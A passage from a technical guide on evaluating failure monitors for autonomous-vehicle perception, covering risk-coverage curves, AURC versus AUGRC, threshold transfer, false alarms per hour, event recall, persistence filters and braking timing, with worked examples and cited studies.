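If the vehicle can accept a selective risk of up to 25%, the highest coverage within that limit is 80%, with a threshold between 0.7 and 0.8. For a limit of 20%, the highest coverage is 50%. Selective risk, unlike generalized risk, can fall as coverage rises. It does so here between 30% and 50% coverage, so the evaluator needs to check the whole curve rather than stop at the first point above the limit.

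Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, analyse this way of choosing and the reverse, in which engineers fix the minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. They prove that the best strategy in both cases is to estimate each input's expected loss and reject the inputs where it exceeds a threshold. Inputs exactly at the threshold may need to be accepted or rejected at random. A team that changes its requirement can therefore keep the same monitor and change only the threshold, provided that the monitor's scores rank inputs correctly by expected loss.

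Some accuracy requirements are impossible for any monitor to meet. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking for this first. If a system is right on a share $q$ of all inputs and the monitor lets through a share $c$, accuracy among those let through cannot exceed $q/c$. In the paper's tests, small language models put the correct diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare disease cases, so even perfect selection of 10% of the cases could not exceed 46% accuracy. The runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested was right on 79.8% of images, so at 90% coverage its accuracy could be at most 88.7% and its selective risk at least 11.3%. Meeting a stricter requirement would take a better detector or lower coverage.

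Advani and colleagues publish a risk-coverage curve for a network that maps lanes from camera images. A frame counts as a failure if the predicted lanes are off by more than half a metre on average. After the monitor that reads only the network's output rejected 20% of all frames, 33% of the remaining frames were failures. After it rejected 40%, the failure rate was 23%. Letting the monitor also read the network's internal values made almost no difference here either. At 20% rejection, the failure rate fell from 32.86% to 32.78%. In one table, Advani and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of frames flagged, which is the reverse of the usual meaning.

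Each point on the curve is an estimate from a limited number of frames. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) advises setting thresholds from confidence bounds, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval for a proportion. With 10 failures among 900 frames let through, the measured selective risk is 1.11%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.9%, so the data don't show with 95% confidence that the risk is below a required 1.5%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which is about identifying molecules, uses an algorithm that takes a target risk and a confidence level and returns a threshold. It then checks on separate data that the risk stays within the target. A threshold for a vehicle needs the same check. Neighbouring frames from a vehicle are also very similar, so the risk estimate is more uncertain than a formula for independent frames suggests.

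### AURC, AUGRC and what their areas hide

Researchers who compare many monitors often summarize each curve by its area, most commonly the area under the selective-risk curve (AURC). Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives far too much weight to failures among the most trusted frames, and they propose the area under the generalized-risk curve (AUGRC) instead.

This happens because the denominator of selective risk is the number of frames the monitor has let through. If the first frame let through is a failure, selective risk starts at 100%. That failure still adds 1/2 to selective risk after two frames, 1/3 after three, and so on. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derive the total weight in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. If a share $u$ of all frames is more trusted than the failed frame, the failure's weight in AURC is $-\ln u$.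 A failure with 1% of frames ahead of it has a weight of 4.6, and one in the middle has 0.69, a ratio of more than six to one. In AUGRC the weight is $1-u$, so the ratio for the same two failures is about two to one.

To illustrate the effect, suppose two monitors score the same ten frames, four of which are failures. When the frames are ranked from most to least trusted, the failures are in places 1, 8, 9 and 10 for Monitor A and places 4, 5, 6 and 10 for Monitor B.

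| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.358 | 0.269 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Failures let through at 30% coverage | 1 | 0 |
| Failures let through at 70% coverage | 1 | 3 |

Monitor B is better by AURC, although it ranks failures above correct frames less often than monitor A and lets through three times as many failures at 70% coverage. Monitor A is better by both AUROC and AUGRC.

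Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. On CIFAR-10, the small photographs used in the out-of-distribution experiments above, one method had both a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than another, yet it ranked second by AURC. A few highly trusted errors out of 446 caused most of the difference, and many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. When they compared 13 scoring methods on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six. They repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance is an unlikely explanation. These results show that the choice of area affects which monitor appears to be best, though they don't prove that the AUGRC rankings are safer in a vehicle.

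AUGRC has a simple relation to AUROC, which one can derive by drawing two frames at random. The first frame sets the threshold: the monitor lets through everything it trusts more than this frame. AUGRC is the probability that the second frame is a failure and gets through. Let acc be the share of frames on which perception is correct. There are two ways for this to happen:

- Both frames are failures, with probability $(1-\text{acc})^2$. The second is the more trusted of the two half the time, which contributes $\tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2$.
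- The first frame is correct and the second is a failure, with probability $\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})$. The monitor trusts the failure more with probability $1-\text{AUROC}$, which contributes $(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})$.

Adding the two gives the formula that Traub and colleagues obtain by integration:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2$$

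For the ten frames in the risk-coverage table, acc is 0.6 and AUROC is 18.5/24, so AUGRC is 0.055 + 0.08 = 0.135. Connecting the generalized-risk points with straight lines and measuring the area under them gives the same number. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) warns that using the value at the right-hand end of each step instead can change a comparison. That method gives 0.155 here. The excess grows with the number of errors, so it matters most when comparing perception systems that differ in accuracy.

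If several monitors watch the same perception system, acc is the same for all of them, and the formula becomes a constant minus a multiple of AUROC. AUGRC then ranks the monitors exactly as AUROC does, so it has the same limitations for choosing between monitors on one vehicle. It adds information when the perception systems also differ, because it improves both when the system makes fewer errors and when the monitor finds more of them.

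The curve at the operating point is more informative than either area. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), on classifiers with some safety-critical classes, reports a method that does better at coverages of 50% to 70% and worse at 80%. Its area looks good, but a user who needs 80% coverage should choose another method. The example vehicle is a more extreme case, with a coverage of about 99.9%, because its false-positive rate is 0.1% and failures are very rare. Nearly all the area comes from coverages at which the vehicle would hardly ever drive. For such situations, Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC, limited to the relevant range. For this vehicle, the range would have to start above 99%, and the plot should be enlarged to show that range.

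### Weigh failures by how much harm they do

So far each failure has counted as 1. The formulas for risk also work when $\ell_i$ is larger for worse failures, an advantage over AUROC, which needs a yes-or-no label. Suppose that, in the same 1,000 frames, a minor error has a loss of 1 and an error that would injure someone has a loss of 100. Two monitors each reject 100 frames and leave ten errors among the frames they accept, so their unweighted risks are identical. If the first monitor's ten errors are all minor, its generalized risk is 10/1,000, or 0.01. If two of the second monitor's ten would injure someone, its generalized risk is 208/1,000, or about 0.21.

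The weights should reflect the situation as well as the type of error. In the simulations of *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), missed detections and blind regions raised the odds of an accident most. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) finds that the same probability of perception failure reduces safety more on open road than at an intersection when the car is driving fast, but less when it is driving slowly. A single weight for intersections would therefore be wrong at one of the two speeds. The weights could also depend on how much steering is needed to avoid the object. When Kaul and colleagues rated errors this way, 98% to 99% fell in the safe range, so a few errors would account for nearly all of the weighted loss.

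A loss already present in the software may not measure severity. Xiong and colleagues trained their monitor on the collision loss of a driving planner. This loss adds up how much the planned path overlaps other road users but does not account for speed, so a gentle bump can score higher than a fast crash. They therefore used only whether the loss was above zero.

Weighting also changes what the monitor should predict. Franc and colleagues showed that the best rule rejects frames whose expected loss exceeds a threshold. Suppose one frame has a 10% chance of containing a minor error with a loss of 1, and another has a 2% chance of containing a missed pedestrian with a loss of 100. The first has the higher chance of error, but the expected losses are 0.1 and 2, so the monitor should reject the second frame first. A monitor that estimates only the probability of an error would reject them in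 the opposite order. Franc and colleagues describe two ways to train a score for expected loss, one of which is to predict the loss by regression.

The weights are partly a matter of judgement, and large ones make the results less certain because two or three frames can decide the outcome. The evaluator should fix the weights before testing, report the unweighted counts too, and check whether the preferred monitor changes when the largest weight is halved or doubled.

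### Count the danger of rejecting a frame

All the risks above treat a rejected frame as harmless. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) made the same assumption in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, which includes an early version of the curve for driving. They trained one network to steer and set the speed from camera video recorded in Switzerland, and a second to predict whether the first would fail within the next two seconds. A failure was a deviation from the human driver's actions, and the loosest of three definitions set the threshold at more than 10 degrees of steering-wheel angle or 5 km/h. The system handed the scenes with the highest predicted risk to a human.

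They plotted the percentage of failures avoided against the percentage of human driving time. Human driving time is 100% minus coverage, and the percentage of failures avoided is recall, so a risk-coverage curve contains the same information. At 10% human driving, they report a safety gain of 52.5% over a system that hands over at regular intervals. Under the strictest definition of failure, 5 degrees or 2 km/h, the gain was only 6.9%. Plotting human driving time makes it easy to see how much human driving a given level of safety requires. But the test treated the human's own actions as the correct answers, so the human driver could not fail. A driver who suddenly has to take over after an hour of boredom is less reliable.

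An older model, which Franc and colleagues trace to Chow (1970), gives each rejection a loss of its own, $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{average cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[\ell_i a_i + \varepsilon\,(1-a_i)\bigr]$$

In the example with 1,000 frames and a loss of 1 per failure, the average loss without a monitor is 0.05. With the monitor it is $0.01 + 0.1\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the loss per rejection. The average falls to 0.02 if a rejection is a tenth as bad as a failure, but rises to 0.06 if it is half as bad, so at this threshold the monitor would be worse than none. The best policy is to reject a frame only when its expected loss if accepted exceeds $\varepsilon$.

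For a vehicle, $\varepsilon$ varies with the situation. Stopping in a car park delays the vehicle by a few seconds, while stopping in the fast lane of a motorway can cause a crash. The motorway therefore needs a higher threshold or a different fallback. Franc and colleagues note that a rejection cost is hard to set when its units differ from those of the cost of an error, such as delay and injury. Fixing a target risk avoids the conversion but leaves the danger of stopping out of the calculation. If the fallback can hurt people, the evaluator should include that harm, which is in the same units as the harm from perception failures.

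### Thresholds that do not transfer

A threshold that meets its target on the test set can miss it on the road. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues showed this with ODIN, an established detector of unfamiliar images. They set a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images and used it on three sets of unfamiliar images. ODIN missed 4.3% of the first set, 11.4% of the second and 50.9% of the third, even though its AUROC on the third set was 0.90. Many benchmarks hide this problem because they use a new threshold for each set of unfamiliar images, which a vehicle on the road cannot do.

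Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how to choose a threshold when nobody knows what will go wrong. They combined three image datasets, two networks and four scoring methods into 24 monitors, which they scored against error labels. Each monitor faced nine threats of the same kinds as in Guérin and colleagues' experiment: new object classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different collections of images:

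- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and examples of the threat to come;
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats;
- ordinary images and examples of all nine.

They then tested each threshold on new ordinary images mixed with the threat in question. Thresholds tuned with examples of that threat, and no other threats, worked best. Without such examples, performance was clearly worse. Adding examples of the other eight threats did not make up for the lack, and they recommend tuning on ordinary images alone if the future threat is unknown. In one of their examples, the eight threats spread the scores of both correct and wrong predictions so widely that the best threshold for the mixture worked badly for the new threat, which may explain the result.

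This result is awkward because engineers install monitors largely to deal with problems they did not foresee. Dang and colleagues conclude that tests with threshold-free metrics, or with thresholds tuned on data like the test data, may not represent performance in use. Their experiments used small photographs, so the size of the effect in a vehicle is unknown. But engineers can easily copy the procedure by leaving one condition, such as snow, out of the tuning data, setting the threshold, and then testing on snow.

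They also found that maximising F1, a common score that combines recall with precision, led to a threshold that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 runs. They fixed this either by balancing the tuning data or by maximising the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct cases accepted. Neither fix suits the example vehicle without changes. If its scores follow the two normal curves described earlier, the g-mean is highest at a recall of 98.6% and a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Compared with the chosen operating point, this catches 8.6 percentage points more failures but raises 14 times as many false alarms. The vehicle needs the threshold that gives the highest recall within a set limit on false positives.

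False-positive rates can drift too. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) sets the threshold of its adversarial-image detector for a false-positive rate of 5%. Mild changes in brightness and contrast made little difference, but under severe pixelation and noise the detector flagged too many harmless images. Resetting the threshold with images from each new condition brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4% in all five conditions tested. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* recommends statistical tests to detect such changes in the incoming data, so that engineers know when to reset the threshold. Conformal methods, which set thresholds with a statistical guarantee, also depend on calibration data that resemble the data in use.

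Resetting the threshold to restore the false-positive rate requires only frames that the perception system got right, which any fleet can collect in large numbers. Measuring recall requires failures, which are scarce, and the new threshold can lower recall. For example, raising the threshold in heavy rain stops needless braking, but the monitor then also fails to flag more of the pedestrians that the perception system missed. The evaluator should therefore freeze the threshold, measure recall and the false-positive rate separately for rain, night, glare and every other condition in which the vehicle will drive, and report the worst condition as well as the average.

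## Convert frame errors into alarms per hour and per mile

The example vehicle's monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per frame. Passengers care more about how often the vehicle brakes for no reason, which depends on how many frames the monitor scores and how its false positives cluster in time.

### From flagged frames to false alarms

The conversion has four steps.

1. Count the frames. At 10 frames a second, the monitor scores 36,000 frames an hour.
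2. Multiply by the false-positive rate. Nearly all frames are correct, so the monitor wrongly flags about 0.1% of 36,000, or 36 frames an hour.
3. Merge the flagged frames into alarm events. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so a reflection that misleads the monitor in one frame usually does so in the next few as well. If the flagged frames come in bursts of six, the vehicle brakes once per burst, or 6 times an hour.
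4. Divide by the speed. At 30 mph, 6 false alarms an hour is one every 5 miles.

With $f$ frames per second, a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ per frame and an average of $b$ flagged frames per alarm event, the first three steps become

$$\text{false alarms per hour} = \frac{3600\, f\, \alpha}{b}$$

The evaluator can measure $b$ only on continuous recordings. Shuffled frames are enough to compute AUROC, but they do not show which flagged frames belong to the same alarm.

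The value of $b$ also depends on the merging gap, which is the longest run of unflagged frames allowed within one alarm event. If the monitor flags frames 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 40, they count as three alarm events with no gap allowed, but two with a gap of two frames. The gap should depend on how long the fallback takes. If the vehicle needs five seconds to brake and get going again, another flagged frame within those five seconds has no further effect. A much longer gap hides false alarms. With a ten-minute gap, an hour of constant stopping and starting would count as one event. Reporting the total time spent in alarm guards against this.

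Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, merged alarms in this way when they tested a monitor in a driving simulator. They assumed that an alarm starts a recovery and did not count further false alarms during it. They also scored windows of about three seconds instead of single frames. One version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.90. At the looser of two thresholds, it caught 76% of the windows shortly before a crash or a departure from the road. Only 33% of its alarms were correct, even though the simulator added rain, fog, snow and darkness to provoke failures. In ordinary conditions it raised a false alarm in 4.2% of windows, or about 50 times an hour, since an hour contains about 1,200 windows. The stricter threshold cut false alarms to about 4 an hour but lowered recall from 76% to 55%.

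### Why nearly every alarm is false

In 1,000 hours, the example vehicle has 6,000 false alarms. It also has one hazardous failure, which the monitor catches 90% of the time, so the monitor raises 0.9 true alarms on average. About 1 in 6,700 alarms is therefore real (0.9/6,000.9).

Bayes' rule gives the same result. If $F$ stands for a hazardous failure and $A$ for an alarm, the probability that an alarm is real is

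$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{P(F)\,P(A \mid F)}{P(F)\,P(A \mid F) + P(\text{no } F)\,P(A \mid \text{no } F)}$$

All the probabilities must refer to the same unit of time. A convenient one here is 0.6 seconds, the length of a six-frame burst. There are 6 million such windows in 1,000 hours, and one of them contains a hazardous failure, so $P(F)$ is 1 in 6 million. The monitor alarms on 90% of failures, and it raises 6,000 false alarms in 6 million windows, which is 0.1%:

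$$P(F \mid A) \approx \frac{0.9/6{,}000{,}000}{0.9/6{,}000{,}000 + 0.001} \approx \frac{1}{6{,}700}$$

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument well known in computer security. Intrusion detectors search a computer's activity logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so that about one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that flagged every intrusion record would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

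Axelsson also converted records to events. Grouping a million daily records in tens gives 100,000 events, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces 100 false alarms a day against two real ones. Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring the alarms long before that point. A vehicle that brakes automatically responds to every alarm, and its hazardous failures are far rarer than the events Axelsson wanted to detect, occurring in one window in 6 million compared with one log record in 50,000.

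Better recall would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. If the example monitor caught every hazardous failure, it would raise 1.0 true alarms per 1,000 hours instead of 0.9, alongside the same 6,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.000015% per frame, assuming that the bursts stay the same length.

This problem would not appear in a balanced test set. If half of the windows contained a failure, 99.9% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Precision measured on a test set is therefore a poor estimate of precision on the road unless the evaluator recalculates it with the real failure rate. The 6,000 false alarms include any that the monitor raises for harmless perception errors. How much these false alarms matter depends on the harm and delay that a needless stop causes.

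### Frame recall and event recall

The true alarms need the same conversion from frames to events. It is tempting to assume that a monitor gets a fresh chance with every frame. Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, made this assumption for a robot arm that must detect a person's hand. If a detector has a recall of $r$ per frame and processes $m$ frames before a collision, the probability that it misses the hand in all of them is

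$$(1-r)^m$$

If a detector has a recall of 90% on each frame and its errors are independent, the probability that it misses a hand in all five frames is 1 in 100,000. But if glare hides the hand in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next four. In the extreme case where all five frames succeed or fail together, the probability of missing the hand in all five is 10%. The same applies to a monitor that watches the detector.

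Misses cluster strongly in recorded data. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, ran a lidar object detector on 1.4 hours of driving and looked for missed objects that could lead to a severe collision. They found 17 frames with such a miss, from only three events. That is 12.1 missed frames an hour, or 2.1 events an hour. (They print the first figure as 12.1 errors per second, which would be 3,600 times too high.) Using the 17 frames, and assuming that every missed vehicle is standing still, they estimate that a car with this detector would have a severe collision every 0.4 hours. The same calculation with three events gives one every 2.4 hours. Three events are too few for either estimate to be reliable, but counting events instead of frames changes the result by a factor of almost six.

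Oboril and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give an example. In a recording of 1,000 frames, one miss that lasts 500 frames gives the same frame error rate as 100 misses that last five frames each, although the consequences on the road are very different.

Event recall is the share of failures during which the monitor raises at least one alarm, and it can be much higher or lower than frame recall. Suppose a test contains 300 failed frames from ten failures, one lasting 120 frames and the other nine lasting 20 frames each.

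| | Failed frames flagged | Frame recall | Failures flagged | Event recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A flags every frame of the long failure and nothing else | 120 of 300 | 40% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Monitor B flags two frames of every failure | 20 of 300 | 7% | 10 of 10 | 100% |

Monitor A has the higher frame recall because the long failure contributes six times as many frames as any of the others. If one alarm is enough to stop the vehicle, monitor B is far better. The example vehicle's 90% is an event recall, since it is a percentage of hazardous failures, not of the frames within them.

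### What a persistence filter does to both errors

Engineers often suppress brief false alarms with a persistence filter, which triggers the fallback only after several flagged frames in a row. The simplified emergency-braking system in Betschinske and Peters (2025), *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, considers braking only after predicting a collision in consecutive frames for more than 0.3 seconds. Stocco and colleagues instead averaged the monitor's score over several recent frames so a single odd image would not raise an alarm.

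A filter that raises an alarm only after three flagged frames in a row removes no false alarms when wrongly flagged frames come in bursts of exactly six. If frames were independent, the chance of three wrongly flagged frames in a row would be 0.001 cubed, or one in a billion, and the same filter would leave the example vehicle with one false alarm in about 28,000 hours.

Real bursts vary in length. Suppose the six bursts in a typical hour last 1, 1, 3, 5, 8 and 18 frames, which still makes 36 flagged frames. Suppose also that, of 100 hazardous failures, 90 have at least one flagged frame, 86 have at least three in a row, 78 have at least six in a row and 60 have at least ten in a row.

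| Flagged frames required in a row | False alarms per hour | Miles between false alarms | Event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 90% |
| 3 | 4 | 7.5 | 86% |
| 6 | 2 | 15 | 78% |
| 10 | 1 | 30 | 60% |

The ten-frame filter removes five out of six false alarms but loses a third of the true ones. With the filter, about 1 alarm in 1,700 is real. It also delays every remaining alarm by 0.9 seconds. The filter misses failures that are short or on which the monitor's score flickers around the threshold. For flickering scores, a rule such as "six of the last ten frames" loses fewer true alarms than requiring consecutive frames.

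Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, so an evaluator should compare the two methods at the same number of false alarms per hour. The clearest way is to plot event recall against false alarms per hour for several combinations of threshold and filter. This plot is similar to an ROC curve, but both axes are based on events the vehicle experiences rather than single frames.

### How event scores can flatter a monitor

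Event recall is a lenient measure, because one flagged frame is enough to count a failure as caught. Research on anomaly detection in time series, such as readings from a water-treatment plant, shows how misleading this leniency can be. For years, most studies in that field used point adjustment, which treats every moment of an anomaly as correctly flagged if the detector flags any one of them. The reasoning was that a single alert is enough for an operator to act.

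Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, tested point adjustment by replacing a detector's scores with random numbers. On data from a water-treatment testbed, the random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment, higher than all seven published methods in the comparison. Without it, their F1 was 0.216. Random scores also came first on three of the other four datasets. The exception was a dataset with relatively short anomalies, which are harder to hit by chance.

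Point adjustment can give a high score to a monitor that flags frames at random. Suppose a recording of 100,000 frames contains ten failures of 1,000 frames each, and the monitor flags 0.5% of all frames. The chance that it flags at least one frame in a given failure is $1 - 0.995^{1000}$, or 99.3%, so point adjustment counts about 9,930 frames as correctly flagged. The monitor also flags about 450 of the 90,000 correct frames, which gives an apparent precision of 96% and an F1 of about 0.97. Counting events instead of frames gives about ten true alarms and 450 false ones, so only 2% of the alarms are right.

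The inflated score comes from counting each caught failure as 1,000 successes and each false alarm as a single mistake. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting event recall together with false alarm events per hour. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) recommends a composite F-score when one warning per anomaly is enough. This score combines event recall with precision on the unadjusted frames. The random monitor would score 0.18, because only 10% of the frames it flags belong to a failure.

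It also helps to calculate the event recall of a monitor that raises the same number of alarms at random. At 6 alarms an hour, such a monitor would catch about 1% of failures that last five seconds, so an event recall of 90% clearly reflects skill. But it would catch 63% of failures that last ten minutes, such as degraded perception in fog, so long failures need a stricter rule. Sørbø and Ruocco describe a variant of point adjustment that accepts an alarm only within a set number of time steps from the start of the anomaly, which makes random guessing much less successful.

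Kim and colleagues propose a different rule, which applies point adjustment only if the detector has flagged more than a chosen percentage of the anomaly. They averaged F1 over all percentages from 0 to 100, and a trained model scored 0.88, while random scores got 0.41. The method distinguishes a trained model from random scores, but it would penalise a monitor that raises one early alarm and then stops, even if the vehicle had already begun to brake.

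Other scores give partial credit. Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, calculate a recall score for each anomaly and then take the average:

$$\text{score} = w E + (1-w)\, C\, O$$

Here $E$ is 1 if the detector flagged any part of the anomaly and 0 otherwise, $O$ is the share of the anomaly it flagged, and $C$ is 1 but can be lower if the flagged frames form several separate runs. The tester chooses the weight $w$. If a failure lasts 20 frames and the monitor flags frames 11 to 15, then $O$ is 0.25, and with $w = 0.5$ the score is 0.625. The tester can also give early frames more weight. If the weights fall evenly from 20 for the first frame to 1 for the last, $O$ drops to 0.19 and the score to about 0.60.

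The formula is flexible, but the average is hard to interpret. A recall of 0.6 could mean that the monitor caught every failure late, or that it caught 60% of them completely and missed the rest. With $w = 1$ the score is event recall, which is easier to understand when reported beside a separate measurement of delay. The precision score averages over alarm events, which is worth keeping because a false alarm then counts once, however many frames it lasts.

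Newer scores have been more reliable than point adjustment, provided that testers do not pick their best result. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested several of them with random detectors on 250 time series. A single random run reached 90% of the best real detector's score in at most 11% of the series. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random runs, that share rose to 98% for one popular score and to between 60% and 64% for scores based on the ROC curve, including AUROC. It stayed at 6% for range-based F1, which uses Tatbul and colleagues' definitions.

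Lyu attributes the AUROC result to each series containing one continuous anomaly. However many frames the anomaly lasts, it is effectively a single positive case, so a useless score can have an AUROC far from 0.5 by luck. A recorded drive with three failures has the same weakness, so a team that trains many versions of a monitor should choose one using other data before testing it on that drive.

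### Per hour, per mile, per demand or per trip

A false-alarm rate can be reported per hour or per mile. Hours suit a monitor whose errors occur at a steady rate over time, and miles suit comparisons with crash statistics. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), from a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, uses distance. If the example vehicle has 6 false alarms an hour at any speed, it has one every 5 miles at 30 mph but one every mile at 6 mph. Reporting the average speed lets readers convert between the two rates.

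The natural unit for a passenger is the trip. A 20-minute trip would have two false alarms on average, and if they occur independently, about one trip in seven would have none. The equivalent unit is a landing approach for an aircraft monitor and might be one pick for a warehouse robot.

Recall is a rate per demand, meaning per occasion on which the monitor is needed, so the evaluator also has to know how often demands occur. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, estimate a similar frequency from recorded driving. They treat each spell of braking at 2 m/s² or more as a hazard that perception must recognise, and they model the hazards that perception misses separately from those it detects late. They also keep separate figures for fast and slow driving, and for intersections and the roads between them.

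Such a breakdown matters because alarm rates vary greatly with road type. Betschinske and Peters ran their simplified braking system on drone recordings of traffic. It would have braked 358 times, but they excluded 108 of these events because the recording lost one of the road users before the predicted collision. The table shows the other 250, which include both justified and false interventions, and the resulting rates. The exclusions may make these rates too low, except on motorways, where the system never braked.

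| Location | Distance driven by cars | Evaluated brake events | Events per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 35,961 km | 0 | 0 |
| Motorway exits | 20,776 km | 14 | 0.7 |
| Roundabouts | 1,101 km | 66 | 60 |
| Intersections | 602 km | 169 | 281 |
| University campus | 124 km | 1 | 8 |

The average over all the recordings is 4.3 events per 1,000 km, but none of these places has a rate close to that. The intersections account for 1% of the distance and 68% of the evaluated events. A company that tested mostly on motorways could report a very low rate and then have frequent events in a city.

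To get an alarm rate for actual use, the evaluator measures the rate in each condition and weights each result by the share of actual driving done in that condition. Suppose the example vehicle's testers spent equal time in three conditions.

| Condition | Share of test hours | Share of operating hours | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 33% | 80% | 2 |
| Rain by day | 33% | 15% | 12 |
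| Rain at night | 33% | 5% | 52 |

The test average is 22 false alarms an hour. Weighted by each condition's share of operating hours, the average is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.15 \times 12 + 0.05 \times 52 = 6$ an hour. Rain at night makes up 5% of the driving but causes 43% of the false alarms. If the operator kept the vehicle parked on rainy nights, the rate would fall to 3.6 an hour without any change to the monitor.

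Recall should again be weighted by shares of hazardous failures, which can differ greatly from shares of driving time. In motorway data analysed by Oboril and colleagues, cars spent 23% of the time at 80 to 100 km/h, but that range accounted for 36% of the time in which a missed vehicle would have been dangerous, because slower traffic ahead was close more often at those speeds.

### False activations on the road

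Automatic emergency braking gives an idea of the alarm rates that real vehicles achieve. Its false activations have the same effect as a monitor's false alarms, although it is not a perception monitor. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) followed 150 trucks from seven US companies on their normal routes for a year. The trucks carried systems from two manufacturers and drove more than 3 million miles in about 85,000 hours. The researchers reviewed video of every emergency-braking activation and sorted each one into one of three groups.

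| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| A crash, near-crash or similar conflict followed | 31% | 60% |
| The system reacted to a real object, but no avoidance was necessary | 68% | 13% |
| The system reacted to no valid object or to one outside the lane | 0.4% | 27% |

Grove and colleagues count only the last group as false, which makes company A look far better than company B. But the middle group also contains braking that wasn't needed. When both groups are counted, about 68% of company A's activations and 40% of company B's were unnecessary, so company B does better.

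Drivers experienced emergency braking less than once every 11 hours on average. If that limit applies to each manufacturer's trucks, company B's trucks reacted to a non-existent or irrelevant object less than once every 40 hours or about that, and company A's less than once every 2,750 hours. The example vehicle, with 6 false alarms an hour, would brake needlessly more than 60 times as often as these trucks braked for any reason. The truck systems are a decade old, so current ones may perform differently.

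A false-alarm rate is more informative if the evaluator also reports how long and how hard the vehicle braked, because a count of activations does not measure their severity. Company A's false activations lasted 0.1 seconds on average and did not slow the truck, while company B's lasted 0.29 seconds with a deceleration of 0.15 g. Many of these activations might not have passed a 0.3-second persistence filter. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, also considers severity. The false-activation requirement in its automatic emergency braking rule for light vehicles refers to peak additional deceleration.

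Published rates may not be comparable because there is no agreed definition of a false activation. Betschinske and Peters find three definitions in the literature, which differ in whether braking counts as necessary when the driver would expect it, when a measure of danger exceeds a limit, or when a collision would otherwise have happened. The last is closest to the harm labels recommended for a perception monitor, but it is hard to apply to recorded drives. If the driver also brakes and there is no collision, the recording does not show whether the alarm was right.

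Betschinske and Peters judge whether an alarm was true by reconstructing what would have happened without braking. The reconstructed car follows its recorded path but keeps its acceleration constant from the moment of the alarm, as if the driver had not noticed the danger. The other road users move as recorded. If the car would have hit one of them, the alarm counts as true. The method assumes that the others would not have reacted, and it is designed to classify doubtful cases as false alarms. An evaluator can apply the same rule to every alarm in a fleet's recordings, whereas human reviewers may disagree about the same scene.

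## Measure whether the alarm comes early enough

Event recall counts an alarm three seconds before a collision the same as one a tenth of a second before it, although only the earlier alarm leaves time to brake. Cheng and colleagues describe the problem for a perception system that runs at 10 frames a second, like the example vehicle's. The car keeps moving towards an object between the detector's first miss and the monitor's alarm. If the alarm takes too long, even full braking cannot prevent the collision. For every failure, the evaluator therefore has to compare the monitor's delay with the longest delay that would still leave enough time to brake.

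### From the start of a failure to a standstill

The sequence from failure to safety has five points:

1. The failure starts, in the first frame whose perception output would lead to harm if the vehicle kept acting on it.
2. The monitor raises an alarm. The time since the start of the failure is the detection delay.
3. The software chooses a fallback, such as full braking.
4. The brakes reach full force.
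5. The vehicle comes to a standstill.

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) towards a stationary obstacle that its detector misses. The car can brake at 6 m/s², and 0.3 seconds pass between the alarm and full braking. The car travels 4.5 metres during this lag and another $15^2/(2 \times 6) = 18.75$ metres while braking, so it needs 23.25 metres to stop.

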